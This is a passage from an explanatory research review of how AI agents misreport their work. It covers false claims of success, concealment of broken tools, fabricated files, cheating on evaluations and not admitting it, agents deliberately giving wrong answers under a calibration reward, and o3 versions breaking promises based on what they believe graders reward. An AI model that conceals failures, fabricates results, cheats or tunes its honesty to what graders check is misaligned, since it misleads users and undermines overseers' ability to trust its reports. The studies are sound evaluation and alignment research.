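Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models another 1,200 times, telling them to use subagents in half of the runs and forbidding it in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%.

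Despite this apparent loss of honesty, a user would have seen fewer misleading reports. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 of 600, so misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%. Delegation may also have changed which reviews stayed incomplete. If subagents finish the easier reviews, the main agent may have less information about what went unread in the rest. Even among incomplete reviews, explicit overclaims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while omissions rose.

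The 80.4% figure shouldn't be applied to agent work in general. It comes from only five tasks, which the researchers revised until agents misbehaved, mostly by testing drafts on Claude Opus. Simpler folders did not reliably produce the behavior. The judge model is a smaller concern. It scored each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a report was an overclaim or an omission.

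### Refunds that never happened

Long reading tasks can lead an agent to stop early. Advani studied shorter conversations from tau2-bench, a public test in which software plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A program then compares the final database with what the task required. Across eight models, agents failed the task in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations.

Advani sorted the failed conversations by the wording of their closing messages. Phrases such as "has been" or "successfully" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an honest failure. By this method, 35.6% of the failures were false successes and 43.5% were honest. The remaining 20.9% contained phrases of both kinds or of neither. A person who read 200 of the sorted conversations agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

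False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check independently whether a problem is fixed, and so is likely to contradict an agent that falsely says it is. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only such domain and it produced only 15 false successes. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. It tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

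Phrase-matching is imprecise, so Advani repeated the study in AppWorld, where no one has to interpret wording. In AppWorld, coding agents handle personal tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. When an agent finishes, it can write "success" or "fail" to a database, and a separate program tests whether the task was done. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded them, along with runs that ended with no status. In the remaining runs that failed, agents wrote "success" 75.8% of the time. Including the two excluded designs would have raised this figure, because whenever they failed a task and wrote a status, they wrote "success".

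Agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks, compared with 70.1% on hard ones. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls to the apps, while those that admitted failure averaged 37. The agents that claimed success seem to have stopped as soon as the task looked finished.

### Why model judges miss it

A company could ask a second model to read each transcript and catch false successes. Advani tried this with five judge models and several sets of instructions, including a checklist and a direction to review the conversation turn by turn. No judge scored an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and did no better.

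The judges reacted to tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated conversations that ended confidently 0.27 to 0.36 points less likely to have failed than conversations that ended with an admission, regardless of what had happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when Advani hid the agent's last message from it. AppWorld has no closing message, so the judges saw only a list of calls to the apps. They took longer lists as a sign of success and scored no higher than 0.54.

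A far simpler program, which counts words and word pairs, did better. After training on labeled conversations, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When each flags the 10% of conversations it rates most suspicious, the program catches 72% of the false successes and the best judge catches 13%. Half of the program's flags are false alarms. Its AUROC was only about 0.67 when it was trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, because it learns the vocabulary of one business.

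Most of the other figures in this section also come from judge models, but some of those judges have an easier task. In OverclaimBench, the judge gets a list of the untouched files and only has to decide what the report says about them. A judge that must find the hidden failure itself has a task closer to Advani's test and may miss many failures. Advani's judges, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are older than those in the latest studies, so newer ones may be less easily swayed.

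### Broken tools and missing files

Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks that they had deliberately obstructed, 40 for each of five kinds of obstruction. They told GPT-5 what had gone wrong in each task and had it check whether the agent's answer disclosed the problem.

| Obstruction | Average share of runs in which the agent hid the problem |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% |
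| The file doesn't contain the information | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 60.7% |

When the file didn't exist, agents wrote a fake one and presented it as the download in 45.0% of runs. This figure excludes runs in which the answer or the file hinted that the content was invented. GPT-5's honesty varied with the kind of failure. It always reported that the file was missing, but it hid a broken reading tool in 62.5% of runs and a missing download tool in 72.5%.

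Ordinary features of a request made concealment more common. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which leaves an agent no obvious place to say that it couldn't open a file. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three of the models, concealment fell by between 22.5 and 40 percentage points. Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual cut concealment from 64–83% to 25–50%.

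In a later experiment, Guo and colleagues gave agents a separate tool for reporting failure. Such a tool seems to help most when the failure is unmistakable. Concealment of the broken reading tool fell from 92.5% to 25.0%. When a similar file was nearby, concealment fell only from 52.5% to 45.0%, perhaps because agents that find something to answer with don't treat the task as failed.

### Two percent of real sessions, or a third

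The rate in real use looks low by comparison. Zhang, of the AI research organization Transluce, applied a judge model to about 8,600 sessions between people and coding agents. Roughly 2% of the public sessions contained severe overselling, meaning that the agent made its work look better, more complete or better tested than the transcript supported.

Most of the gap comes from counting only severe cases. The judge found overselling of some kind in 34.7% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%. To count as severe, a case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Honest mistakes didn't qualify, doubtful cases counted as not severe, and a second model then argued against every severe verdict. In one severe case, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to an agent's questions,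 and the agent invented a choice for each and recorded them as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login it couldn't pass. OverclaimBench would count both simply as overclaims if they concerned files the agent hadn't read.

The denominators also differ. Zhang counts all sessions, including those where nothing went wrong and there was nothing to hide. The other rates change when the same misreports are divided by all runs.

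| Study and setting | Share of failed or incomplete runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues, file reviews | 80.4% | 54.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, broken reading tool | 62.5% | 62.5% (every run is obstructed) |
| Advani, AppWorld | 75.8% | 40.6% |
| Advani, airline and shop | 46.7% | 10.3% |
| Advani, telecom | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Zhang, public sessions, any overselling | not measured | 34.7% |
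| Zhang, public sessions, severe only | not measured | 1.8% |

A session is also a bigger unit than a run. The public sessions come from *SWE-chat*, a collection from open-source developers that averages about ten user prompts per session. Zhang's judge marks a session by its worst moment, even if the agent later corrects itself. If each prompt led to one report, and each report had the same independent chance of overselling, a rate of 34.7% per session would mean overselling in only about 4% of reports. Independence is unrealistic, since an agent that oversells once in a session will probably do it again, but the calculation shows how much the rate depends on the unit.

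Real tasks are probably easier to report on truthfully, too. A developer who replies every few minutes will soon notice a program that doesn't run, so false claims go uncorrected less often. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes frequent overselling by agents that work alone for long periods on difficult tasks with results that are hard to check. It adds that this kind of use probably makes the problem more common and more visible. OverclaimBench was built to imitate these conditions.

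Some of the gap may come from overselling that the judge missed. Zhang found it harder to catch agents leaving something out than making a false claim, because proving an omission meant checking the whole transcript. The sixfold difference between the public sessions and Transluce's own, under the same rubric, is also a reason not to quote any one number as the real-world rate. The two sets of sessions differed in their users, projects and mix of models.

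### Asking the agent whether it cheated

The evidence so far concerns what agents volunteer, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried asking them. Its tests told an agent to hack a simulated computer network to find a hidden string of characters, while following stated rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model tested had sometimes broken those rules, for example by searching the web for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. These are minimum figures, since the model that monitored the runs may have missed some cases.

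When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Some left out the action. Others described it but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a real misunderstanding of the rules. Constantin's article combines these two answers when it says that most "would not admit they had done anything wrong". Only leaving out the action gives the user a false picture of the work, because a user who is told what happened can disagree that it was allowed.

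News stories in early December 2026 reported a large improvement in cheating rates. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relayed the claim that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. The figures come from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker that week. The tracker's cheating test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

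Those numbers compare companies with their rivals, and AISI used different tasks, so the drop from its 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't measure improvement. The numbers also count what agents did, not what they wrote about it. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and filed no report. Cheating and failing to report are separate faults, and an agent could stop one without stopping the other.

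*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in a quick, tentative set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Graders correctly marked some runs as cheating because the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, though these verdicts looked like errors at first. Fable 5.2 seemed to overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. On one task designed to tempt it to cheat, adding a line saying that the environment measured agent behavior cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. A low rate on a test that a model can recognize may not carry over to ordinary work.

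### Successes reported as failures

An agent that ended every task by writing that it had failed would look honest in all of these studies of reporting.

OverclaimBench can miss underclaiming because its judge doesn't review the 366 runs in which the agent touched every file. If one of those agents read all 240 proofs but wrote that it had only sampled them, the run would still count as "all files touched". Even among incomplete reviews, an agent that skipped 20 files but apologized for skipping 200 would get the same "admission" label as one that gave the right number. Advani's customer-service study can also miss underclaiming, because it doesn't classify the closing messages of 8,146 successful conversations.

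Guo and colleagues obstructed every task, so their results can't show whether the instruction to report anything unusual or the failure-reporting tool would also make agents report failure when their tools work. Running the same 200 tasks with nothing broken would answer that. AISI's published answers likewise come from runs in which a model had cheated, so they can't show how often a model that hadn't cheated would say it had.

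Needless caveats are even harder to find in these results. Zhang instructed the judge not to collect honest hedges. A specific hedge can excuse a claim that would otherwise count as overselling, but hedges never count against the agent, however many there are. Researchers could search the public transcripts for sessions in which an agent doubts work that its own test results had already confirmed.

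Advani's AppWorld data are the exception, because agents there recorded a status whether or not they had succeeded. Advani doesn't report how many successes agents marked as failures, but the number follows from the published totals. The two agent designs wrote "fail" 454 times, and Advani lists 454 failed tasks with that status, so they marked no successes as failures. They wrote "success" 2,014 times, of which 1,425 were false, so the other 589 were correct. The top row shows these two results.

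| | Agent wrote "success" | Agent wrote "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 589 | 0 |
| Task failed | 1,425 | 454 |

By this count, agents reported none of their 589 successes as failures, so every report of failure was correct. Reports of success were correct only 29% of the time, and since 24% of these tasks succeeded, a user learned almost nothing from them. Agents reported only 24% of their failures and never reported failure wrongly, which suggests that they did so only when failure was beyond doubt. They could have reported failure much more readily before mislabeling successes became a concern.

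The true number of spurious failure reports may not be zero. The totals match, but the figures for each of the two designs are off by two, so a few misfiled runs could hide a few such reports. Language models can reject correct programs when they review them, as Farrag's 5.9% shows. Another 1,042 AppWorld runs with these designs ended with no status, and some of those agents may have finished the task without reporting it. The status is also a choice between two words, which leaves no room for a caveat.

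The bigger limitation is that the agents ran on older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), all from 2024 or earlier. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI has since rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The AppWorld count provides a baseline from before that change, in which every error was an overclaim, but it can't show whether newer models also underclaim.

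## Whether agents can judge their own chance of success

The agents in Advani's AppWorld data marked most of their failures as successes and none of their successes as failures. To report more failures without mislabeling successes, they would need to identify which tasks had failed. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks, always says "done" and cannot tell which 30 failed. To halve its overclaims, it must report failure on a random half of its tasks, which also mislabels 35 successes as failures. The selective agent in the earlier 100-task example removes 27 overclaims and casts doubt on only 14 successes.

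If an agent can't tell its successes from its failures, training can only change how readily it claims success, and each overclaim that training removes here creates more than two underclaims.

### Scoring a stated probability

Researchers usually test whether agents can judge their own chance of success by asking them for a probability and comparing it with the outcome. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual success rates. To compute it, researchers group reports with similar stated probabilities, find the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of tasks that succeeded, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower values are better on both measures.

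Take five tasks, of which three succeed, and three agents that state different probabilities.

| | Always states 90% | Always states 60% | States 90% for the successes, 70% for the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent that states two different numbers has a gap of 0.1 on three tasks and 0.7 on two, so its ECE is (3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.7)/5 = 0.34. Its Brier score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.49)/5 = 0.20.

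The agent that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but like the earlier agent that wrote "70% sure" after every task, it doesn't help a user tell successes from failures. The agent with the worst calibration is the most useful of the three, because a user who learns that it fails whenever it states 70% can sort every task correctly. The Brier score ranks that agent first, but the score also improves from 0.33 to 0.24 when an agent merely lowers its standard answer from 90% to 60%. That change leaves only the AUROC, the measure of discrimination used earlier, the same.

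*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that some methods achieved a competitive ECE by lowering confidence uniformly across all questions, but their AUROC remained unsatisfactory. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) points out that ECE can also fall simply because a model gets better at its task. For example, an agent that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.30 if it succeeds at three of five tasks and 0.10 if it succeeds at four.

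### Asking before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models of late 2025 attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. The models succeeded on 22% to 35% of the tasks. A fresh copy of the same model, which could read the code but not change it, then estimated the chance of success.

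| Model (actual success rate) | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | After the work, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The researchers highlight a 55-point gap between Gemini's predicted and actual success. After doing the work, it estimated a 77% chance of success, but it succeeded only 22% of the time. Its gap before the work was larger, at 77 points. Overall, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

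Seeing the finished code didn't help the models tell successes from failures. AUROC fell for all three models, from 0.53–0.64 before the work to 0.51–0.58 after it, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the models more confident. One model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task depended on knowing an exact setting in the Chromium browser. After reading the code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

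The models became less confident as they worked. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three quarters of the way through, ten points below its actual success rate. But its estimates fell more on tasks that went on to succeed (46 points) than on tasks that went on to fail (38 points). An agent that based its reports on these later estimates would overclaim less and underclaim more, and its doubts would not help the user identify which tasks had failed.

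The copies that judged finished work saw the code but not the record of how the first agent had produced it. An agent writing its own report has that record, including any test results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself, after every tool call on 500 programming tasks, how likely it was to succeed. Discrimination was significantly better after the agent had submitted its answer than after its first step for only four of the ten models, though the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the agent learned more about the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies differed in their models, the difficulty of their tasks and who made the estimate, so it's hard to say which difference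 explains the opposite results.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. Each model could solve about half the tasks. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts and earned more, although its AUROC did not improve. It had raised its threshold for accepting contracts, which helped because it had accepted too many at first.

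Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the number of the current step. They also show that good estimates for single steps are not enough to give a good estimate for the whole run. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that it has a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right. It will complete about 35% of runs without an error if its errors are independent, but 90% if they all fall in the same runs.

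The kind of tool an agent uses also seems to affect its confidence. In a pilot study with a small model, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that training the model to use web search raised its confidence in wrong answers from 88% to 95% on one set of questions. Training it to run code lowered that confidence from 97% to 89% on a set of math problems. Their explanation is that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something.

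### What looking for bugs changed

Kaddour and colleagues got their best calibration when they told the copy of the agent that judged the finished work to look for bugs and ways the code could fail before giving a probability that it was correct. They asked the ordinary reviewer just whether the code was correct. On one task, a plausible one-line fix failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

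The researchers checked whether such cases were typical by measuring how much the new instructions lowered estimates for working code and for broken code.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Average drop for successes | Average drop for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

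For GPT-5.2-Codex, the whole gain came from lower confidence. A fixed formula, fitted to tasks with known results and applied to its ordinary estimates, reduced its ECE to 0.01, far lower than the bug hunt did. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further on failures than on successes, which suggests that they became better at telling the two apart, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). Even if the differences are real, part of the gain still came from a general drop in confidence. Claude's estimates fell by 14 points on average, and even on successes they fell by 8.

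Lowering every estimate improved calibration here because the models failed most of the tasks. On easier work, the same instruction could make calibration worse. If GPT-5.2-Codex had succeeded at 80% of tasks and given the same estimates, the drop from 73% to 61% would have moved it further from its actual success rate. The bug hunt also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 a task instead of $0.23.

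### Putting the Brier score in the reward

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes it, by having the model attempt many problems and making the outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model expresses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a probability q with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from its reward:

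reward = y − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. If the model states confidence q and its true chance of being correct is p, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore earns the most by stating q = p, and it earns more for answers that are more likely to be correct. In theory, it has no reason to give a bad answer just because it can easily state an accurate confidence in it.

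Several groups have since tested this reward or variants of it. Each row below compares the same model trained with and without a calibration reward.

| Study and test | Accuracy or task success | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, questions like those in training | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other question sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
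| Xuan and colleagues, search agent, Brier reward | 43.1% → 22.3% | 0.53 → 0.09 | 0.60 → 0.94 |
| Xuan and colleagues, search agent, modified reward | 43.1% → 45.5% | 0.53 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| Hathidara, household tasks in a text game | 18.8% → 18.9–20.3% | 0.43 → 0.05–0.12 | 0.71 → 0.74–0.79 |

Damani and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed on familiar questions, while calibration and discrimination improved. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Calibration improved less on unfamiliar questions, where the researchers describe the remaining error as often high. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that the method no longer had a lower ECE than a rival outside the training domain.

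Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identify one reason the method can fall short. Before training, the models they tested stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. A reward can only reinforce numbers that a model tries, so the model may never learn to use low ones. While they trained one model with the reward from Damani and colleagues, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. In tests after training, however, its AUROC averaged 0.82 over eight sets of math problems, compared with 0.73 for the same model trained only to answer correctly.

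Their remedy is to show the model examples covering the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning starts. This raised the average AUROC on the math problems to 0.86 and cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.09. On subjects other than math, the examples used alone nearly halved ECE, from 0.47 to 0.25, but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, a decline that a company tracking only calibration would have missed.

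### Agents that learn to give up, and agents that learn which tasks are hard

When Xuan and colleagues applied the Brier reward to agents that search for answers, accuracy fell in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three sets of questions, in one case by almost half. They attribute the drop to the fact that an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. An agent that has a 30% chance of being right but habitually states 95% confidence earns −0.33 on average, so it gains by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Making an honest attempt and stating 30% would earn 0.09 on average, only a little better than giving up.

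This may also explain the high AUROC of 0.94, since an agent can easily identify failures it chose. Such an agent would rarely overclaim, but its user would get much less work out of it. Xuan and colleagues' modified reward gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. With this reward, accuracy either rose or stayed within a point of the ordinary agent's. ECE and AUROC improved in all nine comparisons, though in most of them by less than with the Brier reward.

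Search agents still end with a single answer to check. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended the method to agents that act over many steps, in games with tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. The agent stated its probability of eventual success at every step, and its reward depended on how closely each estimate matched the outcome of the attempt. Task success hardly changed. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell steeply, but Hathidara attributes much of that to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average stated confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

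In the main experiment, the smaller gain in AUROC came from the agent's confidence better separating hard tasks from easy ones. Hathidara also had the agent attempt each task several times, and training did not detectably improve its ability to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In a second game, that ability did improve, but only in the first few steps. Knowing which tasks the agent finds hard would help a user decide which jobs to delegate, but a user reading a final report needs to know whether this attempt worked.

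Most of these experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest agents. A company could also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate program to read its runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that such a program improved calibration and discrimination across different kinds of task.

### The number on request and the wording in the report

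Users rarely ask for a probability of success, and an agent's report can contain less information about it than the agent would give if asked.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on factual questions. The researchers collected people's ratings of how confident various hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small program to score any sentence the same way. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's ordinary wording was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57. This rose to 0.67 when the researchers told the model to hedge if unsure, and to 0.79 when they asked it to state its confidence as a number. The model therefore had useful information about its errors that its ordinary wording left out. But the numbers it gave were too high, and they were the worst calibrated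 of the three, with an ECE of 0.33, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary wording and 0.23 for the hedged wording.

The confidence a model states when asked doesn't clearly show what the model has worked out, either. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. In small models, stated confidence can provide almost no information about correctness. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), these models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, even though the probabilities they assign to their own words separate right from wrong answers substantially better than their stated confidence does.

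The gap also appears in reports on agents' work. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on logs in which an agent had run a narrow database query and then a broader one whose results never arrived. Each log ended with a user's question that only the broader query could answer. Asked directly whether any data was missing, the model said yes for all 110 logs, but all of them did have missing data, so a model that always said yes would have scored the same. When it answered the user's question instead, on 100 of the logs, it didn't mention the missing data in 73 and used the narrower results as if they were enough.

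Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response" cut those omissions from 73 to 9, but in 83 of the 100 answers given with that sentence, the model mentioned the problem and still answered from the old results. Rocchia also tested for false claims of missing data, using matching logs in which the broader query had returned its data. A judge model found none, with or without the added sentence. These results all come from one scenario.

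Rocchia also tried asking agents for a form alongside the answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In about 70% of these forms, the agent stated that nothing was unresolved. Whenever an agent didn't mention the missing data in its written answer, it didn't mention it in the form either.

Researchers can also train how models word their confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training models to choose hedges that match their confidence, using surveys of the probabilities people attach to common phrases. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on their own set of rated sentences, which improved calibration and discrimination. Both projects concern answers to questions, where a single hedge can cover the whole answer. A work report contains many claims, and the agent may have good evidence for some and none for others.

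## How training rewards shape what an agent reports

An agent that can tell its successes from its failures may still claim success every time if training has rewarded it for doing so. Reinforcement learning rewards each attempt as a whole, including the final message, so training can shape that message even if nobody intended it to.

### What the grader can see

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, the grader runs tests on the finished code. An agent gets the same score whether it writes "fixed and fully tested" or "this may work, but I ran nothing".

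Many tasks have no such tests. If the job was to review 240 proofs, someone has to read and judge the review, and checking it properly could take as long as the review itself. A hurried grader will notice a gap that the agent discloses, but may miss the same gap if the agent claims full coverage. Smyth and colleagues therefore suggest that training may penalize disclosure.

Graders that ignore an agent's message can still reinforce false claims, because many training setups give a single score for the whole run. If the agent's code passes the tests and its message describes a check it never made, the score reinforces the false description along with the code. Smyth and colleagues note that this doesn't inherently favor overclaiming. An honest caveat in a successful run would be reinforced in the same way, so training favors overclaiming only if runs with overconfident messages score higher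 on average.

### Two explanations for overclaiming

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for the false reports they found. One is specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. On this account, some false claims got past graders during training and earned reward, so the agent learned to make them.

The other is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal because pursuing it earned the same reward in training as pursuing the right one. Suppose the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported. Doing the work and saying it was done would then have earned identical rewards, so the agent could have learned either goal without ever fooling a grader. The difference would appear only later, when work was long or tedious enough that an agent with the wrong goal would skip it and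 still report it done.

The two explanations need different remedies. Better checking removes the reward for false claims that graders miss, but it does nothing if training contained no false claims. In that case, a company would need harder training tasks, on which agents sometimes fall short and have to say so. To look for evidence, companies could count the runs in their training logs that earned a high reward despite a false report. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

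*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that graders can teach models to mislead. The researchers studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's judgments or from a model that predicts them. This imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, wrong answers convinced far fewer evaluators.

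With that change, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward covered only the answer, so the explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". Rewarding a model without regard to how it presents its work can therefore leave people doubting good answers. On the programming task, however, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

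OpenAI blames its graders for false reports by o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, but the card describes no experiment that isolates this cause. To correct the problem in GPT-5, OpenAI set tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting it. GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 in all four areas OpenAI tested.

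The correction didn't carry over fully to long, feasible work. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, all released after that change, claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. These figures don't show how much the honesty training helped, because they include no versions that skipped it. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will be enough, because the pressure to look finished is present throughout training. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that standard safety training removed one kind of learned misbehavior in chat-like tests but not in agent tasks.

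### When the model learns something new about its grader

If a model's honesty depends on what it believes about its grader, then changing those beliefs should change how honest it is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behaved, so that the copies would have no behavior to imitate.

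Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only with a certain file-editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

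The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second test, where the model had to falsify figures in a regulatory report to succeed. In a separate experiment on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided with the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices among those three changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear on average over 14 tests but mixed on some of them.

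This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about its grader, but it doesn't show that graders caused the false reviews in OverclaimBench. OpenAI never released these versions of o3, the documents described situations much like the tests, and the main test measured broken promises, not reports.

The 9% figure also matters for underclaiming. The version that most often broke its promise under one set of documents was the most honest under the other. A model this responsive to the documents might also learn to report failures that never happened if a grader rewarded admissions without checking them. The experiment couldn't test for this, because a copy that kept its promise couldn't finish the task, so any admission of failure was true.

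In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post about the same work, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may only change what a model expects graders to reward. The model might then report honestly only where it expects someone to check.

### When claiming success pays

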